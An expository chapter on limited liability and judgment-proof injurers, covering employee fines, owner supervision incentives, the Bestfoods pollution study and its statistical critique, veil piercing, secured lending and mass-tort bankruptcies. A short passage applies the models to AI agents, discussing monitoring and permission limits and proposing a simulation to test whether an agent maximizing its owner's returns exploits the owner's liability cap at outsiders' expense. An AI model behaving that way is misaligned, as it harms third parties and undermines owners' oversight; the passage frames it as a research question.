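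Shavell found that the best level of damages for a company to pay could be above or below the harm, because higher damages push wages up and higher wages push product prices above the true cost of production. But he thought this result was mainly of theoretical interest and that damages should ordinarily equal harm. To adjust damages, courts would need to know how care affects the risk and how customers respond to prices. Inflated damages would also make other employees, whose incentives were already adequate, too cautious.

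Polinsky and Shavell proposed that the state should penalise careless employees directly. They argued that the state can take more from a person than an employer can. Someone who fails to pay a civil judgment rarely goes to jail, and the employer has to find the assets first. Someone who faces jail for not paying a criminal fine will exhaust his savings and borrow from relatives. If the state could collect $100,000 from the employee in the example, an accident would cost him both his pay and the fine. He would average only $28,000 if he were careless, so he would take care. The employer would have to pay somewhat higher wages to cover the risk of a fine, but its total costs would fall from $50,000 to $38,000. They would fall to $37,000 if the court deducted the fine from the company's damages, which Polinsky and Shavell recommended so that the company did not pay twice.

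Fines are also limited by what the employee owns. In another of their examples, where the harm is $1 million and the job is worth $50,000, the employee would take efficient care only if he had at least about $939,000 in collectible assets. Where fines fall short, they favoured the threat of prison, provided that the social cost of imprisonment is not too high. They preferred to punish only negligent employees, because this gives employees a stronger reason to take care and, if it works, the state seldom has to imprison anyone. The company should remain strictly liable, so that its prices cover the harm that still occurs.

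### When the employer cannot pay either

Sykes's argument that vicarious liability leads to efficient care assumes that the employer and employee can together pay the damages. If they cannot, the employee ignores any damages beyond the value of his own assets and job, and the company has little reason to correct him because it ignores any damages beyond its own assets. Vicarious liability shifts the damages from the employee to the company, but limited liability ordinarily keeps them from reaching the company's owners.

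Suppose a company's agents have a 2% chance each year of causing $2 billion of harm, and the owner could cut that chance to 0.5% by spending $10 million a year on closer supervision. Expected annual harm would fall from $40 million to $10 million, so the supervision would be worth its cost to society. But an owner that can lose at most $200 million would reduce its own expected loss by only $3 million, from $4 million to $1 million, so it would not pay for the supervision.

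| Owner's assets at stake | Owner's yearly saving from supervision | Spends the $10 million? |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $0.75 million | No |
| $200 million | $3 million | No |
| $667 million | $10 million | Indifferent |
| $1 billion | $15 million | Yes |
| $2 billion | $30 million | Yes |

The break-even stake is the cost of supervision divided by the reduction in the chance of an accident, here $10 million divided by 0.015. As with spending on care, it depends on how rare the harm is but not on how large. If supervision cut the chance of a $20 billion harm from 0.2% to 0.05%, expected harm would again fall by $30 million, but an owner would need about $6.7 billion at stake before supervision was worth its cost to them.

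An owner who declines the whole package may buy part of it. If the first $1 million of supervision cut the chance of harm from 2% to 1.4%, the owner with $200 million would save $1.2 million and would buy it. That owner would not spend the remaining $9 million, which would save it only $1.8 million but would save society $18 million. Supervision also protects the company from its agents' ordinary mistakes. If close supervision saved $8 million a year in refunds and spoiled work, this owner would buy all of it, and outsiders would get the extra safety free. The cap therefore most weakens the incentive to buy supervision that benefits only outsiders.

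Supervision can also create evidence against the owner. Kraakman described an argument by Jennifer Arlen, a law professor, that a company may avoid monitoring its employees because what it discovers can make it liable. Suppose that in the example, victims could prove their case only half the time without records of what the agents did, and that supervision would produce those records. An owner who does not supervise would then expect to pay in 1% of years instead of 2%, so supervision would save it only half a percentage point of its stake. The break-even stake would triple to $2 billion.

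One remedy Kraakman discussed is to make the company liable only if it failed to monitor properly. An owner who supervised would then owe nothing, while one who did not would face the full 2% risk. This lowers the break-even stake to $500 million, because supervising also frees the owner from liability for the remaining 0.5% risk. The rule still gives too little incentive to the owner with $200 million, whose expected loss of $4 million is less than the cost of complying. Because a negligence rule does not limit how much of the activity a company undertakes, Kraakman also described mixed rules that add some strict liability to a duty to monitor.

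Dividing a penalty between the company and the agent does not help if the agent cannot pay. In older models, the division made no difference, because the employer could undo it through wages. Pommey (2026), in *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers*, showed that this result depends on the employer ensuring that the agent has enough money to pay its share, which an employer has no reason to do. Suppose a regulator imposes a fine of $10 million, half on the company and half on an agent who owns $100,000. Together they will pay $5.1 million, so the company asks for only as much care as it would under a fine of that size. Pommey found that a regulator who only wants to make an accident as unlikely as possible should charge the whole fine to the company.

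Polinsky and Shavell favored fining employees and Pommey did not, but their assumptions differ. In Polinsky and Shavell's article, the state can take money from employees that the employer cannot, and it reduces the company's liability only by what the employee pays. In Pommey's model, the employer and the regulator draw on the same wealth, and any liability the regulator assigns to an agent who has no money left goes uncollected. Polinsky and Shavell also found that fining employees achieves nothing if the state can take no more from them than the employer can.

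Pommey acknowledged two difficulties with charging only the company. The company may give up a worthwhile business because it expects to lose money, or it may be unable to pay such a large fine, in which case the regulator may collect more by pursuing the agent as well. Pommey also studied two partners who might both be unable to pay. They agree that whatever the business has left after an accident goes to the partner whom the regulator charges less, which Pommey compared to creating insolvent subsidiaries to avoid fines. When the partners are equally wealthy on average, the regulator does best to split the fine equally.

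### An agent with nothing to lose

All these models assume an agent who can lose something. In Polinsky and Shavell's formula, an employee takes care up to the point where

−p′(x) · (wₙ − wₐ + f + t) = 1.

Here x is the cost of the employee's care and p(x) is the chance of an accident, so −p′(x) is how much one more dollar of care reduces that chance. The terms in brackets add up to the employee's loss from an accident, which is the wage without an accident, wₙ, minus the wage after one, wₐ, plus any fine, f, and the burden of any prison term, t.

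An AI agent is the extreme case. It has no savings or wages to lose, and no court can fine or imprison it in a way that would matter to it. Every term in the brackets is zero, so the threat of loss produces no care. An employer can still motivate a human worker without savings by offering a bonus for a year without accidents. Sykes noted that some workers will also be careful whatever they own, because an accident that injures others could kill them too. Software that replaces a truck driver lacks this reason to be careful.

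What remains is the owner's own spending. Write s for what the owner spends each year on training the agent, monitoring it and restricting what it has permission to do, and q(s) for the chance of an accident after that spending. If a court holds the company liable for what the agent does, the owner minimises

s + q(s)y,

where y is the owner's assets at stake. This is Shavell's basic model with supervision in the place of care. The complications about wages and fines have gone. A rich owner would choose the efficient amount of supervision, because it would bear the full cost of an accident and would not have to pay anyone extra to be careful. In that respect an AI agent creates a smaller problem than an employee does.

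Everything then depends on y. With the figures in the supervision example, an owner with $1 million at stake would pay at most $15,000 a year to reduce the chance of a $2 billion harm from 2% to 0.5%. If the company had human employees, the state could threaten them with prison, and some might refuse to do something reckless. A company without employees lacks that restraint unless the state can penalise the owner personally. Making the AI agent liable would not replace it. In Pommey's model, assigning a third of the damages to an agent with no money reduces the damages that the owner has to consider by a third.

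The formula does not show how much safety a dollar of supervision buys, and the comparison with employees could mislead on this point. *Beyond master-servant*, a 2005 chapter on tort law, starts from the premise that organisations ultimately determine whether their agents strive to take cost-effective precautions. With people, much of that influence depends on fear of the consequences. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, checking a tenth of the employee's work, backed by a $20,000 penalty, would make him careful all the time and cut the chance of an accident from 4% to 1%. The same checks on an agent with nothing to lose would prevent only the errors they caught in time, reducing the chance to about 3.7%.

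However, an owner who finds a fault in a program can correct it in every copy at once, which no employer can do with its staff. Software can also record all its actions more cheaply than an employer can follow a worker around. Sykes's favourable case, in which the employer can cheaply see whether the agent is taking care, might therefore be more common with AI agents. But a record helps only if the owner can use it to spot dangerous actions and stop them before they cause harm. If the agent acts faster than anyone can review the record, the owner has to rely on training and on limits to what the agent can do. An owner renting a model that another company trained has to rely mostly on the limits.

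The cost of supervision matters as much as its effectiveness. If software cut the cost of supervision in the example from $10 million to $2 million, the break-even stake would fall from $667 million to about $133 million, and the owner with $200 million would buy the supervision. An owner with $1 million would buy it only if it cost less than $15,000.

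## Measured effects on real firms and in laboratory experiments

The models predict that owners with less to lose will spend less on care and supervision, but not how much less, because that depends on what care costs and achieves in a particular business. The effect is hard to measure because researchers can seldom see what a company spends on safety, and small companies differ from large ones in many ways besides the amount they can lose. Small companies may have older equipment, less experienced staff or a more dangerous line of work, so if they cause more accidents, the judgment-proof problem is only one possible reason.

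Economists often measure the effects of limited liability by studying changes in the law. When a court or legislature changes how much some owners can lose but not others, researchers can compare how the two groups behave afterwards. Much of this work concerns pollution, because American plants have to report it and cleaning it up can cost more than the polluter owns.

### Moving dangerous work into small firms

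A large company can reduce its liability by leaving dangerous work to a company with few assets. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, looked for signs of this in the American economy, focusing on hazards that make workers ill many years after exposure. The damages are large, and the delay gives a company plenty of time to avoid paying them. For example, a manufacturer could stop making a hazardous component and buy it from a small supplier. Workers who fell ill twenty years later might have a claim only against the supplier, which could have closed by then.

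Changes in liability rules in the early 1970s made this kind of avoidance more attractive. Ringleb and Wiggins analyzed the entry of small firms between 1967 and 1980 using regressions, which estimate how one quantity varies with another while holding others constant. In a later book chapter, they linked the changes in liability to substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors, and suggested that the shedding of hazardous work by companies may be a significant problem.

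Pommey cites a study of firm entry as evidence that large firms deliberately buy risky inputs from small firms with few assets. Entry figures cannot establish this, because they do not show who bought from the new firms, how much the new firms owned or why anyone founded them. Small firms may enter a dangerous trade because specialists do the work more cheaply or more safely.

*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002) estimates how strict liability affects the frequency and severity of unintended pollution releases. Many American states have their own versions of the federal law on toxic waste, and only some of these laws impose strict liability on polluters. The paper bases its estimates on these differences between states and on changes over time.

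They found that strict liability reduced both, but only when they allowed for the possibility that pollution also influences the law. A state may adopt strict liability because it has many spills, which would make the law look ineffective, or even harmful, in a simple comparison with other states. The result therefore depends on how well their statistical model captures why states pass such laws.

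The effect of strict liability varied with firm size. Alberini and Austin suggested that small firms, which are partly sheltered from liability, may have specialized in riskier production. However, the number of small firms had not necessarily grown, which is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of Ringleb and Wiggins. The two studies cover different hazards and different laws, so both could be right. Dangerous work can also move into existing small firms, which a count of new firms would not show.

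### The Bestfoods decision

In 1998 the US Supreme Court decided *United States v. Bestfoods*, a case about when a parent company must pay to clean up its subsidiary's pollution. The decision gave parents in some parts of the country more protection than before and changed little for parents elsewhere. Akey and Appel (2020) used this difference in *The Limits of Limited Liability* to measure how plants respond when a parent has less to lose.

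The case arose under Superfund, the federal law on toxic sites that Congress passed in 1980 after chemicals seeped out of Love Canal, a former industrial dump in New York State. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can clean up a site and charge the parties responsible, or order them to do the work, even if the site closed long ago. The average clean-up of a site on the agency's priority list has cost $43 million, and cleaning up Love Canal took 21 years and cost $400 million. The agency claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura. All three companies filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered a fraction of each claim.

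Superfund makes the "owners or operators" of a site pay. A parent company is liable as an owner only if a court pierces the subsidiary's veil. Congress did not say when a parent counts as an operator, and the federal appeals courts, each of which covers a group of states, disagreed:

| Test for treating a parent as an operator | Federal circuits |
|---|---|
| The parent had the power to control the subsidiary | Fourth, Eighth, Ninth |
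| The parent actually controlled the subsidiary, for example through its daily operations | First, Second, Third, Eleventh |
| A court could pierce the subsidiary's veil under state law | The remaining circuits |

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the first two tests. A parent that keeps its corporate veil intact is now liable only if it operated the polluting facility itself, for instance through a joint venture with the subsidiary or through one of its own employees who directed the work there. A parent does not become liable by appointing the subsidiary's directors, approving its budgets and capital spending, and setting its general policies.

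A parent can therefore decide how much money a plant has for safety and still owe nothing when the plant's pollution bankrupts the subsidiary. Taking direct control of the plant could make the parent liable, so the parent has a reason to avoid direct control even where closer supervision would make the plant safer.

### How plants responded

Akey and Appel compared plants in the seven circuits where the ruling gave parents new protection with plants in the circuits where parents already had it. Their data came from the EPA's Toxic Release Inventory, to which plants report the pounds of each listed chemical they release. The sample ran from 1994 to 2003 and covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. About half the plants were in the newly protected group. Because Superfund clean-ups deal mainly with contaminated land and groundwater, they concentrated on waste that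 plants put into the ground, such as in landfills.

The main estimates compare plants with the same parent and plants that use the same chemical, so a parent's financial troubles or a nationwide shift away from a chemical should not affect the result.

Akey and Appel estimated that ground pollution rose by about 5–9% at the newly protected plants relative to the others in the five years after the ruling. Before the ruling, pollution in the two groups had followed similar trends. Pollution did not rise at plants without a parent company, which had nothing to gain from the decision, so a regional boom or a change in local attitudes is an unlikely explanation. The increase remained when Akey and Appel left out any one circuit or looked only at states on either side of a border between the two groups.

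Plants can pollute more because they take less care or because they produce more. The EPA also records whether plants take steps to reduce pollution at its source. Plants reported changes to their production processes, such as modifying equipment or piping, in about 5% of the records. After the ruling, newly protected plants became 15–17% less likely to make such changes. Their use of cheaper measures, such as better record keeping and maintenance schedules, did not change. Output and employment did not change measurably either, which suggests that owners spent less on care while producing about as much as before.

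That supports Shavell's prediction about care. It is a weak test of his prediction that owners with capped losses will take on too much risky activity, because output at existing plants does not show whether companies opened additional hazardous plants. Akey and Appel also noted that the costs of preventing and cleaning up ground pollution are often fixed, and fixed costs do not affect how much a plant produces.

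A parent's protection matters only if its subsidiary cannot pay, so the increase in ground pollution should be largest among financially weak subsidiaries, which is what Akey and Appel found. The estimates below measure the change in the logarithm of ground pollution, so 0.05 corresponds to an increase of roughly 5%.

| Group of plants | Estimated change after Bestfoods |
|---|---|
| All subsidiaries | 0.047 to 0.086 |
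| Plants with no parent company | −0.018 to −0.006 |
| Subsidiaries slower than average to pay suppliers | nearly 0.09 |
| Subsidiaries quicker than average to pay suppliers | negative, but not consistently significant |
| Listed parent with a clean-up under way | 0.249 |
| Listed parent with no clean-up under way | 0.057 |
| Listed parent closer to financial distress | 0.378 |
| Listed parent further from financial distress | 0.125 |

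Parents near distress may have cut spending on pollution control to free money for more urgent needs. The increase also came mainly from companies whose executives' pay rose most when the share price became more volatile. These comparisons are less reliable than the overall one. The differences between groups are often significant only at the 10% level, meaning chance alone would produce a difference that large up to one time in ten. Akey and Appel also warned that, within these smaller groups, the newly protected plants differed from the others in several ways before the ruling.

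The ruling may also have changed how much money parents left in their subsidiaries. The share of subsidiaries with a high-risk credit score rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.3%. Parents may have put in less capital once a subsidiary's insolvency became cheaper for them, or fines and clean-ups may have used up cash, so that subsidiaries took longer to pay lenders and suppliers. If the first explanation is right, owners responded to a lower cap on their losses by lowering it further. The data do not separate the two explanations, and Akey and Appel did not detect an increase in the number of subsidiaries that closed.

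Investors appear to have valued the protection. Around the oral arguments in March 1998, when the judges' questions may have revealed how they would rule, shares in parents with more plants in the affected circuits outperformed those of other parents by 0.8% to 1.5%. The gain appears over one to two weeks but not in the three days around the hearing, and the shares showed no measurable reaction when the Court announced its decision in June. Other news could therefore have moved the shares.

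### Did total pollution rise?

The 5–9% figure depends on a statistical choice that other economists have criticized. In nearly 85% of the records, a plant released none of the chemical into the ground, while a few plants released enormous amounts. Akey and Appel therefore added one to the number of pounds and took the logarithm. The logarithm keeps a few huge polluters from dominating the results, and adding one avoids taking the logarithm of zero, which is undefined.

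The method gives great weight to small changes at clean plants. The logarithm of a plant's waste rises by 4.6 when the waste goes from zero to 100 pounds, but by only 0.7 when it goes from 1 million to 2 million pounds. The first change therefore counts more than six times as much in the regression, although the second adds 10,000 times as much waste.

Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, tested this method on the data from six published papers, including Akey and Appel's. They recommended a Poisson regression, which assumes that the expected number of pounds, y, depends on the explanatory factors x as

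E[y | x] = exp(xβ).

The Poisson model accepts zeros without adjustment, and its coefficients describe proportional changes in expected pounds of pollution. Under this model, the Bestfoods coefficient changed from +0.047 to −0.050 (standard error 0.138). The 95% range runs from a fall of about 27% in expected pollution to a rise of about 25%, so the estimate is compatible with an increase of 5–9%, no change or a substantial decrease.

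Cohn and colleagues then looked for the reason the sign changed. Neither adding one to the number of pounds nor dropping plants that always reported zero made much difference in this case. Most of the gap came from changes in how widely emissions varied around their average. Suppose, for example, that one plant releases 100 pounds a year and another releases 10,000. After a legal change, the first releases 200 and the second 9,800. Total pollution has fallen by about 1%, but the average logarithm has risen by about 0.34, because the small plant doubled its emissions while the large one cut its own by only 2%.

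If something similar happened after Bestfoods, many owners became less careful while a few large polluters cut back, perhaps for unrelated reasons. The logarithms would then reflect how the ordinary owner behaved, and the total would be a better guide to the harm to outsiders. Cohn and colleagues were more skeptical, arguing that coefficients from the logarithm-plus-one method have no natural economic meaning and can have the wrong sign. In three of the six papers they re-examined, the coefficient changed sign under Poisson regression.

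Their test of Bestfoods is also limited, because they repeated only the simplest of Akey and Appel's regressions, which does not compare plants with the same parent or the same chemical. Akey and Appel also reported that adding 1,000 pounds instead of one before taking logarithms made no material difference to their results, but this check does not address the change in how widely emissions varied. The criticism does not apply to the findings on process changes and credit scores, because those regressions measure whether something happened and use no logarithms. The evidence that protected parents let their plants spend less on prevention is therefore stronger than the evidence that total pollution rose.

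The 5–9% estimate, even if it is right, measures only the effect of closing one way around limited liability, which both groups of parents had before and after 1998. The subsidiary's own assets remained at stake, courts could still pierce the veil, and a separate federal law regulated waste at plants that were still operating. Many of the subsidiaries could presumably have paid for a clean-up themselves, so the ruling would have changed nothing for their owners, but the estimate averages over their plants along with the rest.

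### Laws that gave owners more to lose

A small oil or gas producer can escape paying for environmental damage from its drilling by going bankrupt. In 2001, Texas began requiring producers to buy private insurance for damage beyond what their own assets would cover. According to the American Economic Association, whose journal published a study of the change, insurers based premiums on a driller's safety record and its ability to cover environmental costs. Drillers with few assets or poor safety records therefore had to pay more to stay in business.

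Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the state's administrative records to compare how small and large producers responded. Small firms' environmental outcomes improved substantially, and they produced less. Larger firms with better environmental records took over most of the production that small firms gave up. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, and Boomhower thought its cost to society may have exceeded its benefits.

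In Texas, the activity level changed as well as care, unlike after Bestfoods. A plausible reason is that producers pay a premium every year, while a Superfund clean-up is only a possible expense in the distant future. The Texas results support Shavell's prediction about activity, since some doubtful projects disappeared once producers had to pay for the risk.

The requirement raised what owners could lose, but it also brought in insurers who checked each driller's record and set premiums accordingly. Some of the improvement may have come from those checks, or from the premiums, which would burden a small firm even if it drilled safely. The study measures the combined effect of these changes in one industry in one state.

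A 2008 court ruling, *Apex Oil*, gave lenders a new reason to press struggling borrowers to pollute less. A company that reorganizes under Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code can normally discharge old debts, meaning it no longer has to pay them. The ruling made it harder to discharge clean-up obligations for certain pollutants, so those obligations could reduce what was left for the company's creditors.

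*Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution*, a 2022 conference paper, traced the ruling's effects on financially weak companies that released the chemicals it covered. Their bond prices fell, the interest margins on their loans widened, and they released less pollution. The lenders charged for the risk, as Easterbrook and Fischel expected of voluntary creditors, but only after the law shifted part of the outsiders' losses onto them.

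The studies of Bestfoods, Texas and *Apex Oil* agree on the direction of the effect. Firms took less care where the law reduced what their owners could lose, and caused less harm where it increased what owners or lenders could lose. In all three settings, the response came mainly from small or financially weak firms, as the theory predicts. A general trend in American industry probably would not produce that pattern. The size of the response is much less certain, because each study measures a different outcome and none compares full liability with a complete cap.

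### What a laboratory can isolate

Legal changes affect real firms in more than one way at a time. The Texas law raised what firms stood to lose, but it also brought in insurers, and Bestfoods may have influenced which companies the EPA chose to pursue. Companies also choose their own assets, and their reasons for doing so may themselves affect safety.

A laboratory experiment can remove these complications. Subjects receive money and decide how much of it to spend on reducing the chance of an accident that would harm other participants. The experimenter caps how much each subject can lose. If subjects with lower caps spend less on prevention, the caps must be the cause, because they were assigned at random.

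The same method could test finer predictions. An experimenter could give subjects sums of money close to the size of the harm and see whether they take the excessive care that Miceli and Segerson predicted. In company accounts, other differences between firms would hide such a narrow effect.

*Risk, Ambiguity and Efficient Liability Rules*, a 2016 working paper by Lampach, Boun My and Spaeter, used an experiment to study liability under ambiguity, when people do not know the probabilities. This matters for new technologies, where an owner cannot look up the chance of a disaster. An owner who dislikes ambiguity might be more careful than the standard model predicts, while an optimistic one might be less careful.

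Laboratory stakes have to be small, which is a bigger problem the rarer the accident. If a subject can lose $20 and the chance of an accident is 10%, the expected loss is $2, which is enough to make someone think about prevention. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected loss is a fifth of a cent. Almost any choice then costs the subject the same, so experimenters learn little from the choice about what the subject would do with a company at stake. They therefore have good reason to study fairly common accidents, even though these are the least like a catastrophe.

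Subjects also decide alone and for themselves, whereas managers, boards, lenders and investors all influence a company's safety spending. A student who sees another participant lose money may feel guilty, but a shareholder may never learn who the victims were. Experiments can therefore show that a cap on losses changes people's choices when everything else is equal, but not how strong the effect is inside a company.

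### From pollution to rare catastrophes

Pollution is easier to study statistically than catastrophes because it happens far more often. The Bestfoods data contain about 500,000 pollution records, one for each chemical at each plant in each year. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 companies each have a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe every year because their owners spend too little on care, and that proper care would reduce the chance to 0.01%. The group would have about an 82% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, compared with 98% if it took proper care. A clean record would therefore do little to show whether the companies were careful.

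Researchers who want to know whether a cap on owners' losses makes catastrophes more likely therefore have to measure care directly. Akey and Appel's evidence on changes to production processes comes closer to doing so than their evidence on pounds of waste, but it covers only whether a plant took certain steps. It does not cover measures that would limit the damage after an accident, which a capped owner has the least reason to buy.

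Liability for ground pollution also tends to come later than liability for a sudden catastrophe. Superfund sites are often abandoned, and Ringleb and Wiggins studied diseases that appear long after exposure. Managers may neglect such harms because they expect to have left by then, or because a struggling company needs cash now, whatever its legal exposure. This neglect may account for part of the effect measured in the pollution studies. That part would be weaker for an AI system that caused a major cyberattack, because its owner could be in court within months.

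Another difference points the opposite way. A subsidiary that pollutes may well be able to pay for the clean-up, but a catastrophe costing many times a company's assets would exhaust them. The pollution studies support the claim that owners respond to what they can lose, but nobody can calculate the net effect for larger harms from a 5–9% change in landfill.

For AI developers, the argument still rests mainly on theory. Trout applied economic models to frontier AI companies and did not measure how their safety spending varies with what they could lose. A test like Akey and Appel's would need a legal change that affected some developers but not similar ones, and comparable records of their safeguards, such as how many staff monitor their agents or how often they test a model before release. Because there are only a few leading developers, even a large effect might be hard to distinguish from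 ordinary differences between companies.

AI agents would be easier to test than AI developers. A researcher could put an agent in charge of a simulated firm, vary the firm's assets across thousands of runs and record how much the agent spends on preventing harm to outsiders. This would show whether an agent told to maximize the owner's returns exploits the cap on the owner's losses without being told to. It would not show how the owner would respond to the results, or how much the owner would pay to change the agent's behavior.

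## Court cases on owners who keep assets out of reach

The Supreme Court gave parent companies extra protection in Bestfoods. Owners can also protect themselves by choosing which company holds the assets, which lenders rank ahead of accident victims and when a company files for bankruptcy. Lawyers call this judgment proofing. American courts have allowed some of these methods and blocked others.

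### Splitting a business into thin companies

In the early 1960s, a New York taxi hit and severely injured John Walkovszky. The cab belonged to the Seon Cab Corporation, one of ten companies in which William Carlton held shares. Each company owned two cabs, and each cab apparently carried only the $10,000 minimum of liability insurance that the state required. The companies had little else for a victim to take, because lenders apparently held mortgages on the cabs and city law barred creditors from taking the valuable taxi licences, known as medallions.

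Walkovszky sued the driver, all ten companies and Carlton himself. He argued that the companies operated as a single business, with common financing, supplies, repairs, employees and garages, and that dividing it among ten companies defrauded anyone a cab might hit. Suppose each company was worth $5,000 beyond its insurance. A bad accident could then cost the owners $5,000, compared with $50,000 if one company had owned the whole fleet.

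In 1966, New York's highest court ruled for Carlton by five votes to two. Fuld (1966), in *Walkovsky v Carlton*, wrote for the majority that the law lets people incorporate a business specifically to escape personal liability. He said Walkovszky could collect from all ten companies if they were really one business, but could reach Carlton's own money only by showing that Carlton was running the taxis for himself and using the companies as a front, for example by moving personal funds in and out of them at will. Walkovszky had given details about the shared garages and staff but none about Carlton's money, so the court dismissed the claim against Carlton and allowed Walkovszky to amend it.

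The ruling therefore protected Carlton's personal wealth more than it protected the division of the fleet. Fuld also wrote that thin capital alone should not make an owner liable, because thousands of New York drivers each owned a single cab through a company with the same minimum insurance, and the same rule would have made them liable too. If $10,000 was too little to protect the public, he wrote, the legislature should raise the minimum.

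Judge Keating, dissenting from Fuld's opinion, thought the legislature had meant the insurance minimum for people who could not afford more, not as a shelter for owners whose profits would have paid for more. On his account, the owners had put too little capital into the companies from the start and continually taken out their income. He would have let victims sue any shareholder who took part in running a company that served the public and began with too little capital for the accidents its ordinary business was certain to cause. He would have spared owners whose companies could not afford more insurance or had lost their money through competition or bad luck.

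Walkovszky then filed an amended complaint. In the New York Appellate Division's *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1968), four of the five judges found that he had now sufficiently alleged that Carlton and his associates ran the fleet in their individual capacities. The fifth judge saw only vague conclusions and no new facts. Carlton therefore still had to answer the claim, even though he had won the best-known American decision in favor of thinly capitalized companies.

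### When courts pierce the veil

State courts use different tests. New York courts look at whether the owner used his control of the company for his own business instead of the company's. California's test is wider. In *Minton v. Cavaney*, a 1961 case that Keating relied on, a girl drowned in a public swimming pool. The pool's operator leased it and never had any substantial assets. Justice Roger Traynor wrote that owners are personally liable if they treat the company's assets as their own, present themselves as answerable for its debts, or provide inadequate capital and actively take part in running it.

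An owner who runs a company with too little capital but keeps its money strictly separate would probably be safe from personal liability under the New York test and at risk under the California one. A passive investor in the same company would probably be safe in both states. Keeping separate accounts costs very little compared with providing adequate capital, so a test based on separate accounts is more likely to hold careless owners liable than owners who planned to leave victims unpaid.

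In a 1991 study of about 1,600 reported American cases, the law professor Robert Thompson found that courts pierced the corporate veil in about 40% of them. The rate was about 31% in tort cases and 42% in contract cases, although a contract creditor could have protected itself in advance. He found no case in which a court made the shareholders of a publicly traded company pay.

Those percentages cover only disputes that reached a published decision, so they do not necessarily contradict the common view that veil piercing is rare. Lawyers who work for a share of the winnings seldom bring hopeless claims, and owners with a weak defense often settle. The figures therefore do not measure the chance that an ordinary victim of a company with little capital will recover money from its owner.

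Victims can also try to recover money that the owner has already taken out of the company. Fuld pointed out that Walkovszky could first win against the company and then sue to recover dividends or property that it had wrongfully distributed. State laws on fraudulent transfers also let creditors pursue property that a debtor gave away to avoid paying them. But LoPucki wrote in *The Death of Liability* (1996) that reversals are relatively rare because the procedures are so burdensome and the exceptions so numerous.

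### Borrowing ahead of victims

A company can also pledge its assets to a lender, who then ranks ahead of accident victims. If the company owes the lender more than the assets would fetch at auction, a victim gets nothing by forcing a sale. Many creditors in that position write off the debt, and the company stays in business. If a victim does force a sale, a new company with the same owners can buy the equipment and let the old one keep using it. LoPucki observed that owners who personally guaranteed the loan still owe the bank, but not the people their company injured.

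In a 2008 model by the economists Yeon-Koo Che and Kathryn Spier, secured loans do not always make owners less careful. The owner in the model lacks money and must raise capital for a business that may harm bystanders. For a given amount of borrowing, the owner takes more care when the loan ranks ahead of victims' claims than when it ranks behind them.

A lender who ranks ahead of victims gets its money back even after an accident, so it doesn't charge for accident risk. A lender who ranks behind them may lose everything, so it demands a larger repayment. That larger repayment reduces what the owner keeps if no accident happens, and so leaves the owner with less to lose from an accident.

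The invented company from the earlier worked example shows the size of the effect. It has assets of 300 (all amounts are in millions of dollars), could cause harm of 1,000, and must borrow 200 to operate. There is no ordinary interest, and the lender is assumed to predict correctly how careful the owner will be. If the lender ranks ahead of victims, the owner repays 200, has 100 left to lose, and spends about 3.5 on care. If victims rank first, the lender asks for about 212, so the owner has only 88 to lose and spends about 2.8.

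But an owner whose lender is repaid before accident victims will borrow too much. Suppose the owner borrows 260 and pays itself the extra 60 as a dividend. The lender is still safe, so it charges nothing for the risk of an accident. The owner now has only 40 to lose, too little to make any care worthwhile.

| Loan | Owner's stake | Spending on care | Chance of an accident | Left for victims after an accident |
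|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, ranking ahead of victims | 100 | 3.5 | 5% | 100 |
| 200, ranking behind victims | 88 | 2.8 | 5.7% | 300 |
| 260, ranking ahead of victims | 40 | 0 | 10% | 40 |

The owner gains about 4.5 by taking the larger loan, but society's expected cost of care and harm rises from 53.5 to 100.

Ranking victims first removes the temptation, because any lender would then charge for the extra risk, but it also makes the company less careful when it borrows only what it needs. Che and Spier proposed a compromise, a limited seniority rule. A company can borrow ahead of victims up to a fixed limit, and any further loan ranks behind them. With a limit of 200, the company in the example gets the loan it needs on the terms that produce the most care. If it borrowed the extra 60, it would have to repay about 67, and the owner would end up about 1.5 worse off.

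The rule depends on setting the right limit, which differs between companies. In this example, a limit of 260 would change nothing, and a limit of 100 would raise the cost of a loan that the company needs. Victims may also prefer to rank ahead of the lender. With the loan of 200, their expected uncompensated loss is about 40 if they rank ahead and 45 if they rank behind, even though accidents are slightly more common when they rank ahead. Che and Spier judged the rules by their total cost to society, which is lower when the lender ranks first. Under any of the rules, a company with assets of 300 leaves most of a harm of 1,000 unpaid.

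### Bankruptcy after mass harm

A company can also file for bankruptcy after the claims arrive. The asbestos company Johns-Manville did this in August 1982, while its assets still exceeded its recorded debts. It faced about 16,000 lawsuits and expected many more. Claimants asked the court to dismiss the bankruptcy case, but the judge refused because the bankruptcy code does not require a company to be insolvent before it files.

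The reorganization plan moved every asbestos claim, including those of people who had not yet fallen ill, to a trust, and claimants could no longer sue the company. The trust also received the right to most of the company's shares, so the shareholders did not keep the whole business. This fits LoPucki's description of bankruptcy for a large insolvent company, in which the debts disappear and the creditors become the owners. Bankruptcy fixed the owners' loss near the value of the company, however many people later fell ill. The trust used up its first endowment, and from 1995 it paid new claimants 10% of the value of their claims. In 1994, Congress wrote a similar procedure into the bankruptcy code for asbestos cases.

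Johnson & Johnson, the health products group, tried to get this kind of settlement without going bankrupt itself. Tens of thousands of people claimed that its talc powder had given them cancer, which the company denies. In October 2021, Johnson & Johnson used a Texas law that lets a company split in two and choose which new company takes which debts. One took the consumer products business. The other, LTL Management, took the talc claims and filed for bankruptcy two days later. Lawyers call this maneuver the "Texas two-step".

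If Johnson & Johnson had left LTL without assets, claimants would have had a strong argument that the split was a fraudulent transfer. The group therefore promised to pay LTL's talc debts up to the value of the consumer business, about $61.5 billion. In January 2023, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit ordered the dismissal of LTL's bankruptcy case because the same promise meant that LTL was not in financial distress.

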